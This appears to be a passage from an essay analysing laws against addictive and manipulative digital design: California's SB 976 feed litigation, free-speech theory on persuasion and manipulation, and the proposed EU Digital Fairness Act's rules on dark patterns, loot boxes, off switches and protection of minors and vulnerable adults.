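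Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and described their systems in detail. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (August 2026), the trial judge, Edward Davila, refused to block the rules on feeds. The companies had argued that their feeds carry a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that software works this out by predicting, for example, how likely the user is to like a post or watch a video to the end. If a user's feed is full of cat videos, nobody at the company has decided that cats are good. The feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests. Removing hate speech does express a company's judgement, but SB 976 leaves platforms free to do that.

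Comparing a feed to a mirror helps in deciding who is speaking, but it fits awkwardly with the reason for the law. California passed SB 976 because it believes that feeds change how minors behave, for example by keeping them up at night. A feed could do this without expressing a message of its own, just as slow music in a shop can lead customers to buy more wine without telling them anything.

Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could still show that the rules are unconstitutional. He also declined to suspend them during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The companies took their case to the Ninth Circuit in September (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026), and California filed its answer in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

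California has passed another law, AB 1709, which forbids "psychologically exploitative" features for children aged 15 and under from 1 January 2027. The same three companies sued over it in November, arguing that the state is making decisions that belong to parents (Smalley, 2026, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*). That argument would be weaker against SB 976, which allows parents to consent.

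### The listener's autonomy

The posts in a feed are people's speech, even if the feed itself is not. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief in which three civil liberties and internet groups argue that SB 976 violates teenagers' own rights. Davila had rejected a similar argument from the companies because the law removes no posts and minors can still search for them. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. Search helps Mia less if she has never heard of something she would love, but she can still follow people and see what is generally popular, so the law slows discovery without ending it.

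The philosophical case for listeners goes back to an article by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). Scanlon argued that people who regard themselves as autonomous could not accept a state with the authority to decide for them what to believe or what is worth doing. Two kinds of harm therefore cannot justify restricting speech:

1. Listeners come to believe something false.
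2. Listeners do something harmful because the speech led them to think it worth doing.

The state may still stop an inventor from publishing a simple recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people a means of killing and not a reason to kill.

In 1991, the legal scholar David Strauss defended a similar idea, the persuasion principle, which holds that a government may not restrict speech out of fear that it will persuade people to do something harmful. By persuasion, Strauss meant an appeal to reason, loosely defined. He argued that a government that withholds arguments to control what people do is using their minds for its own purposes, much as a liar does.

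The US Supreme Court has reasoned in the same way about advertising. Virginia once prohibited pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices, although the price of one antibiotic ranged from $1.20 to $9 within a single area. The state feared that customers would leave careful pharmacists for cheaper ones. In 1976 the court struck down the ban as "highly paternalistic", preferring to assume that people will see their own interests if they are well enough informed. Twenty years later it struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices, which the state had defended as a way to reduce drinking. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts should be especially sceptical of rules that keep people ignorant for "their own good". The EU places similar trust in consumers when it prefers informing them to prohibiting products.

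Rhode Island still had other ways to reduce drinking, such as taxing alcohol. The objection is to controlling what people do by controlling what they know, even when the goal is reasonable.

These arguments are strongest for adults. Scanlon's argument assumes that people can weigh reasons for themselves, and Mill excluded children from the harm principle. American law nevertheless gives minors considerable First Amendment protection. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and said that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

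### Whether the argument protects manipulation

Scanlon's principle covers harm that happens because speech convinced somebody. When Leila is still watching at one, autoplay has not convinced her that another hour is worthwhile, so a rule against autoplay does not restrict speech for being persuasive. Clips in Owen's feed, however, helped convince him that everyone needs to unwind, so a law that removed them to protect him from that idea would violate Scanlon's principle.

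Scanlon's 1972 principle goes too far in barring false beliefs from counting as a harm, which would undermine ordinary laws against deceptive advertising. Scanlon later gave it up in that form. Strauss's version avoids this problem. A lie makes its victim pursue the liar's aims instead of her own, so respect for autonomy justifies condemning lies as well as protecting persuasion. If Ravi's chatbot hints that it has one more thing to tell him when it doesn't, Strauss's principle does not protect the company. The Supreme Court similarly holds that the Constitution does not protect misleading advertisements.

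Mia's advert for face cream falls between these cases, because it was truthful but timed for a moment when she was unhappy. For adults, the Supreme Court's decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) suggests that American courts might protect such timing. Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed, which drug companies' sales staff used to tailor their pitches. The court struck down the law and held that a state may not burden speech because the state finds it "too persuasive".

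The platforms relied on *Sorrell* against SB 976. Davila accepted that data about an audience can make a message more compelling, but found no message in the feeds for the data to improve. On this reasoning, oddly, a company that uses what it knows about people to push its own product has a stronger free speech claim than one that uses the same knowledge to show them whatever holds their attention. Strauss's principle partly supports this distinction, since an advert at least gives people a reason. But if the wrong is exploitation, the advertiser may well be the worse offender.

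A technique can be speech even if it is meant to prolong use. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and a ban on cliffhangers would plainly restrict speech. A better test than purpose is whether the technique works through what the words or pictures convey. By that test, autoplay looks more like conduct, because it works the same way whatever the next clip shows. Personalised ranking is harder to classify, because it responds to the user's behaviour but determines which ideas reach her. The companies' strongest argument is about ranking and does much less to protect autoplay.

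### Why officials may be poor judges

Someone could accept all this and still oppose laws against manipulative speech, because officials would have to decide what counts as manipulation. Governments seldom admit to suppressing an argument because it is convincing. Vermont's legislature complained that the market for ideas about medicines was one-sided because drug companies spent so much on marketing. Even if that was true, the audience was doctors, who are better placed than most people to judge claims about drugs. If a state can treat doctors' decisions as distorted, it can treat almost anyone's that way.

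The danger is greatest in politics, where a party in power will find its opponents' slogans more manipulative than its own. This is a good reason not to give any agency a general power over manipulative speech, and it supports rules that an official can apply without judging anybody's message. It does not show that the state should do nothing, because courts have long separated fraud from honest salesmanship, with some mistakes. Distrust of officials also does not limit the company's power over what people see, and Owen cannot vote out the people who run his feed.

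### Rules on age, defaults and functions

Two Californian laws fared differently when challenged as vague. SB 976 survived a complaint that "addictive feed" was too vague because, as Nelson explained, the definition describes how the feed selects posts and does not depend on the word "addictive". California's Age-Appropriate Design Code prohibited dark patterns that lead children to act in ways "materially detrimental" to their wellbeing. In March 2026, another Ninth Circuit panel kept that ban blocked in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* because it did not make clear what it prohibited (Smith, 2026). Sunstein had worried that a right against manipulation would be too vague, and the same problem arose with this much narrower rule. The defect may be fixable. EPIC, a privacy group that backed California, points out in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that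 the judges objected to the wording and did not find that the ban burdened speech.

Rules about content also face a stricter constitutional test, and the court applied it to the rule on like counts. The rule depended on what the platform communicated, since a platform could show Mia a post but could not tell her that 4,000 people liked it. The court held that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging optional filters. Hiding the count resembles hiding the price of alcohol, since both keep true information from people for their own good.

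The rule that makes minors' accounts private survived because it applies regardless of what they post. Yet it arguably restricts Mia more than hiding like counts would. She can live without like counts, but a private account stops her from reaching anyone she isn't connected to, even if she wants to publish a poem or campaign for a bus stop. A content-neutral rule makes it harder for officials to favour ideas they like, but it can still take away a good deal of someone's autonomy.

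SB 976's use of age and defaults also has drawbacks. Mia's parents can change the defaults but Mia can't, so for her they work as restrictions. From January 2027, platforms must apply the law to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult, so Owen may have to establish his age to keep a feed he likes. The trial court found that software can estimate ages in the background. This would spare Owen from showing identification, but the platform would have to examine him to estimate his age.

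A rule about functions is also blunt, because it treats a feed of guitar lessons like a feed of videos about dieting, and it still misses a lot. SB 976 does nothing for Leila, who is an adult. Its restriction on feeds would let a platform give Mia an endless stream of videos, as long as it did not use information about her to choose them. The restriction also would not stop a companion app from pleading with a lonely teenager. A legislature could require the app to close the chat when a user says goodbye, without regulating what the chatbot says. But if the chatbot has spent the previous hour telling the teenager that nobody else understands her, only a rule about what it may tell her would help.

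## The proposed Digital Fairness Act: which limits may be set for adults

European lawmakers aren't bound by the First Amendment when they regulate feeds, so they have more freedom than American lawmakers to decide how far to restrict adults. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would remove some features and products entirely for children, while mostly giving adults a way to switch them off.

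### What the Commission has proposed

The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the law at issue in *Compass Banca*, and carry its substance over into a regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so one text would replace 27 national versions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the more important reason for the change. The Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly, and it wants to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements.

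Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording largely comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which binds only platforms. Article 10 would also cover, for example, an airline that sells insurance on its own website. An annex lists ten practices that would always be illegal, including false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission could extend the list through a delegated act, without a new law from Parliament and the member states.

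Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and "streaks", which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the draft, the rule also covers AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. Ravi could then stop his companion chatbot from pleading with him at bedtime, but he would have to find the setting first.

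The proposal states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". This less noticeable change may matter as much, because the 2005 directive applies only to practices that affect such a decision, and it was doubtful whether staying in a chat or a feed was one.

The rules on games are the strictest. Games that sell loot boxes, which are virtual chests whose contents the game picks at random, would have to show the odds and let any player turn the boxes off. Games could not sell loot boxes, faster progress or an advantage over other players to anyone under 18. A game that sells its own currency would have to show what each item costs in real money, and the currency would stay off for minors until a parent approved it.

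A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer actively accepted it, and cancelling would have to take only a few clicks. Amazon's "Iliad" cancellation process would probably not meet the second requirement.

The proposal leaves two large matters to the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children outright (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*), and it would also deal with how companies establish users' ages. The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

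### Six measures and what they cost a willing adult

The table ranks six kinds of measure by how much they usually limit a willing adult, someone like Owen who knows what a product does and wants it anyway.

| Measure | Example | What a willing adult loses | Paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Games show the odds of loot boxes | A moment's reading | None, because the choice stays the same |
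| Easy exit | Subscribers can cancel in a few clicks | Nothing | None, because it carries out the subscriber's own decision |
| Off switch | Users can disable autoplay | Nothing | None, because it only adds an option |
| Protective default | Autoplay starts off (rejected for adults) | A click or two | Soft, because it affects only people who have not chosen |
| Ban on a technique | No pre-ticked add-ons | Depends on the technique | None, soft or hard |
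| Ban on a product | No paid loot boxes (minors only) | The product | Hard, if it applied to informed adults |

Disclosure is the easiest measure to justify, but it may help less than it seems to, because many people will misread the odds even when they are accurate and on the screen. Suppose a football game sells chests at €3 each and accurately displays that 1% of them contain a famous striker. About 37% of players who open 100 chests, at a cost of €300, still won't have him (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), though a player might assume that 100 chests will be enough.

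The subscription rules fall into two categories. Quick cancellation places no burden on a subscriber who wants to stay, but the rule on free trials requires her to say that she wants to continue, and she loses the service if she forgets. The free-trial rule is therefore a protective default and a mild form of soft paternalism, since it is based on the assumption that a customer who says nothing hasn't decided to pay.

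An off switch is weaker than the self-exclusion registers that gamblers join, because unless the switch comes with a lock, Leila can turn autoplay off at ten in the evening and back on at one in the morning. It does give her a moment when she has to decide, which her feed never did.

Bans on techniques are the hardest to classify. A shop that falsely claims to have only five jackets left is deceiving its customers, and a ban protects them from a wrong they never agreed to, so even Mill would not have objected. One test is whether anyone who fully understood a technique could still want it. Nobody wants a false stock warning, which stops working once the customer knows it is false. A passenger who wants insurance might like a pre-ticked box, but under a ban he only has to tick it himself, so the ban is soft paternalism at most. But Owen fully understands endless scrolling and likes it. A ban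 would take it away from him for his own good, which is hard paternalism, even though the law would be addressed to the company.

Banning the sale of loot boxes would likewise overrule adults who know the odds, set aside €20 a month and enjoy the suspense. The Commission has not proposed a ban. Its proposal would show adults the odds and let them decide whether to see loot boxes at all.

### Why the line falls at eighteen

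A theory based on autonomy needs a reason to treat Mia, who is fifteen, differently from Owen. The obvious reason is that respecting people's decisions presupposes some ability to make them, and a fifteen-year-old's ability is weakest where these products apply pressure. Mia may know which friends she trusts but not understand why a game prices its swords in gems. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, under EU guidance platforms should already avoid exploiting children's "lack of commercial literacy" and turn off streaks and autoplay for them by default.

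Mia's values are also still forming, and a habit that takes hold at twelve can shape what she wants at thirty. Keeping some influences away from her for a few years may leave her better able to govern her life later. The same reasoning is risky for adults, who would never get the choice back under such a rule. It is safer for children because the restriction expires, in Mia's case after three years.

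Neither reason justifies setting the limit at exactly eighteen. A seventeen-year-old who budgets carefully for loot boxes may be a better judge of them than a man of forty who can't stop buying. But to test each player's judgement, regulators would have to examine what players were thinking, which they do badly and should not want to do. A fixed age is unfair to some people near the line, though a seventeen-year-old loses little by having to wait to buy loot boxes.

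It is less clear why parents may approve a virtual currency but not a loot box. If a child's judgement is not yet good enough, her parents usually decide for her, and California lets them consent to a personalised feed. The Commission could reasonably answer that loot boxes resemble gambling, which parents normally cannot authorise either, but that answer relies more on the product's danger than on the child's autonomy.

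Rules for minors also affect adults, because a company has to know who is a minor. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) describes a leaked draft in which the bans apply when a company is "aware with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. The draft treats minors as a significant audience once they make up a quarter of a game's players, and it accepts an age rating suitable for under-18s as evidence that a game is aimed at them. Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026) calls the number of games this would cover the biggest open question for players. A studio that can't tell which players are minors might drop loot boxes for everybody, and a rule meant for children would then restrict adults too.

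The alternative is to check ages, which has its own drawbacks. In July 2026 the French parliament banned under-15s from social media, and France's Constitutional Council objected to the law's effects on free expression and privacy and to its method of verifying age. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, would rather ban practices that harm people of all ages, and add special protection for children only where they need it. That would spare Owen an age check, but he would lose the feed he likes if endless scrolling were one of the banned practices. Turning such features off by default for everyone would be a better compromise. Companies would then have to check the ages only of people who wanted to turn them on.

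### Adults whose judgement is impaired

Suppose Peter is booking a flight to his wife's funeral. The airline's website offers him a flexible ticket, a seat upgrade and priority boarding, each with a warning about what might go wrong without it. On an ordinary day he would have refused them all, but he accepts them because he can't bear to think about it.

The 2005 directive gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", none of which applies to Peter. Article 5(3) of the proposal refers to disability, age and credulity, and adds any specific "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement easily fits this description. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that people can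 be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as because they belong to a category. The new test might even cover Ravi's loneliness, which the Commission does not accept as a vulnerability under the AI Act's ban on exploitation.

Peter's vulnerability in this sense changes the standard for judging the airline, since an authority can ask how its page would affect a grieving passenger instead of an average one. It doesn't take any decision away from him. That seems right on an autonomy view. Peter's judgement is impaired for a while and about some things, which is a good reason to stop others from taking advantage of it, and perhaps to give him a few days to reverse a large purchase, but no reason to treat him like a child. Unlike Mia, he has settled values to return to when the worst is over, and he can be asked what he wants.

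Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an EDRi adviser, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the revised test demands too much. The adviser argues that exhaustion, money worries and loneliness can all change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect such states and adapt to them. Some members of the European Parliament agree. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, told colleagues that most people can be cheated online and that everyone is at risk.

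Article 5(3) restricts traders, so lowering its requirement of gravity would do much less damage to anyone's freedom than it would in a rule that blocked vulnerable people's purchases. Such a rule would need the requirement, because almost everyone is tired or worried some of the time. A lower threshold in Article 5(3) would mainly burden honest companies, which cannot tell when a customer is tired or worried.

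The proposal deals with that problem by making some duties depend on what the company knows. A company could not use profiling to set a personalised price that is reasonably likely to harm someone it knows, with reasonable certainty, to be vulnerable. It would not have to collect more data to find out whether someone is vulnerable. This avoids giving companies an excuse to monitor people's moods, but it also rewards them for avoiding learning who is vulnerable.

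The narrow scope of Article 12 is harder to defend. The preferred policy package in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 covers only minors and the use of sensitive data such as health records. Suppose a woman of forty deletes a selfie and sees an advert for face cream a minute later. Article 12 would probably not protect her, so she would have to rely on the general rules against manipulation and unfairness. If the advert is wrong because it targets someone at a vulnerable moment, her age should not make that much difference.

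### Who should have to change the settings

EDRi's main complaint is that the proposal leaves users to find the setting that turns off features companies have designed and tested to keep them watching. EDRi and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had both asked for such features to be off by default. In EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), they would be turned on only if the user explicitly chose them.

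Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. That is a good argument against a ban but not against a protective default, because adults who like streaks could turn them on. The impact assessment contains stronger reasons for leaving the features on. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected turning them off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Disruption is likely, because people often keep the default. But if a business model would suffer badly because autoplay was off until users turned it on, many users presumably did not want it very much.

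The Commission's consultation offers some support for the critics. Among respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to opt in. This support is limited because respondents chose to take part and the figure excludes everyone who opposed action.

Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, fears that the off switch will become another "stupid cookie banner", with people having to make a set of choices before they can use any app. Any system that makes people choose carries this risk. If features such as autoplay were off by default, apps would not need a banner, unless companies kept asking users to turn them on, and the ban on nagging should limit that. The argument for this default is that people who have never considered autoplay have not decided to have it, and it does not assume that users can't be trusted to decide.

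A protection proposed for children could also help adults. South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (July 2026) reported EU demands for a version of social media without endless scrolling or autoplay. If platforms have to build this version for children, letting adults use it too would cost them little.

Domínguez de Olazábal also raises the possibility of a feature that manipulates people in breach of Article 10 but has the off switch that Article 17 requires. The final text should make clear that the switch is no defence. Otherwise a company could argue that anyone who had not found the switch had agreed to be manipulated.

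### Objections from industry and scholars

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that a new law is unnecessary because existing EU law already deals with these harms. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank EPC, reports this argument and grants it "surface appeal". Even Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design. But authorities have to prove unfairness case by case, and the practices have spread in the meantime. A blacklist removes much of that burden. The companies' argument is more convincing about Article 10's general ban, which mostly extends familiar wording to more traders.

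In a joint industry letter of March 2026, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and its co-signatories objected that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence insufficiently robust. The opinion they cite dates from October 2024 and concerns the Commission's review of existing consumer law, not the later impact assessment, though it is a fair reason to read that assessment sceptically.

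*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, warns that badly designed rules could take useful features away from people who use them responsibly, and that intrusive rules could drive vulnerable users to less safe services. Many self-excluded gamblers in Sweden went on gambling, which shows that this can happen. The warning is a much stronger argument against bans than against a switch, because nobody has to evade a switch.

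Sibony and colleagues call the Digital Fairness Act's title a misnomer, because the act would govern all commercial practices towards consumers, including those in ordinary shops. It would also govern gambling. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the lotteries' trade body wants an exclusion, which would be strange in a law about compulsive use.

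The definition in Article 17 also needs to be clearer, because people disagree about how much use is "excessive". Three hours a night may be excessive for Leila but not for Owen. As long as the law only requires an off switch for these features, a vague definition does Owen no harm. The KIDS Act bans the same kind of feature, so its definition has to be much more exact.

Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to have delegated power to update the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops, because sellers invent new tricks faster than legislatures can act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether a new outright ban is an essential element of the law, which only Parliament and the Council may decide. For adults who want a feature, the power under Article 17 is fairly safe, because the Commission could only add features that people may switch off. Under Article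 10, however, it could ban practices outright. It could prohibit endless scrolling, for example, even for adults who want it, without a vote in Parliament. The final text should therefore limit the Article 10 power to practices that deceive people or obstruct their decisions.

### What the €13.7 billion measures

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. 张 estimates that the proposal would cost business €678 million a year and avoid €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035. Spread evenly, those losses come to €8-9 billion a year, which suggests that lost time makes up around €5 billion of the annual total.

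These figures deserve some caution. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) estimates the total financial harm from unfair digital practices at no less than €7.9 billion a year. Either the two estimates measure different things, or the Commission expects its law to be very effective.

Most of the official case rests on welfare. The explanatory memorandum describes risks to people's economic interests and to their mental and physical wellbeing, and lists reducing the "detriment" that consumers suffer as its first aim. Autonomy is a supporting argument. In its announcement, as summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), the Commission criticises manipulative design for affecting people's ability to make informed choices. Academic supporters appeal to both welfare and autonomy. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) write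 in *Digital Fairness Act* that such design can undermine users' "autonomy and well-being".

The rules depend on autonomy more than the memorandum does. Article 10 prohibits an interface that is likely to manipulate people, whether or not they lose money. Virkkunen argued that adults should get a switch because they should be able to choose, while accepting that addictive design can harm them too. If the law had been based purely on welfare, its drafters would have had to ask whether adults would be better off without the features, and might well have restricted them more.

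The estimate of lost time also depends on people's own decisions. An hour of scrolling is a loss for Leila because she had decided to be asleep. Owen says he loses nothing by scrolling for the same hour, so counting it as lost time would mean assuming he is wrong.
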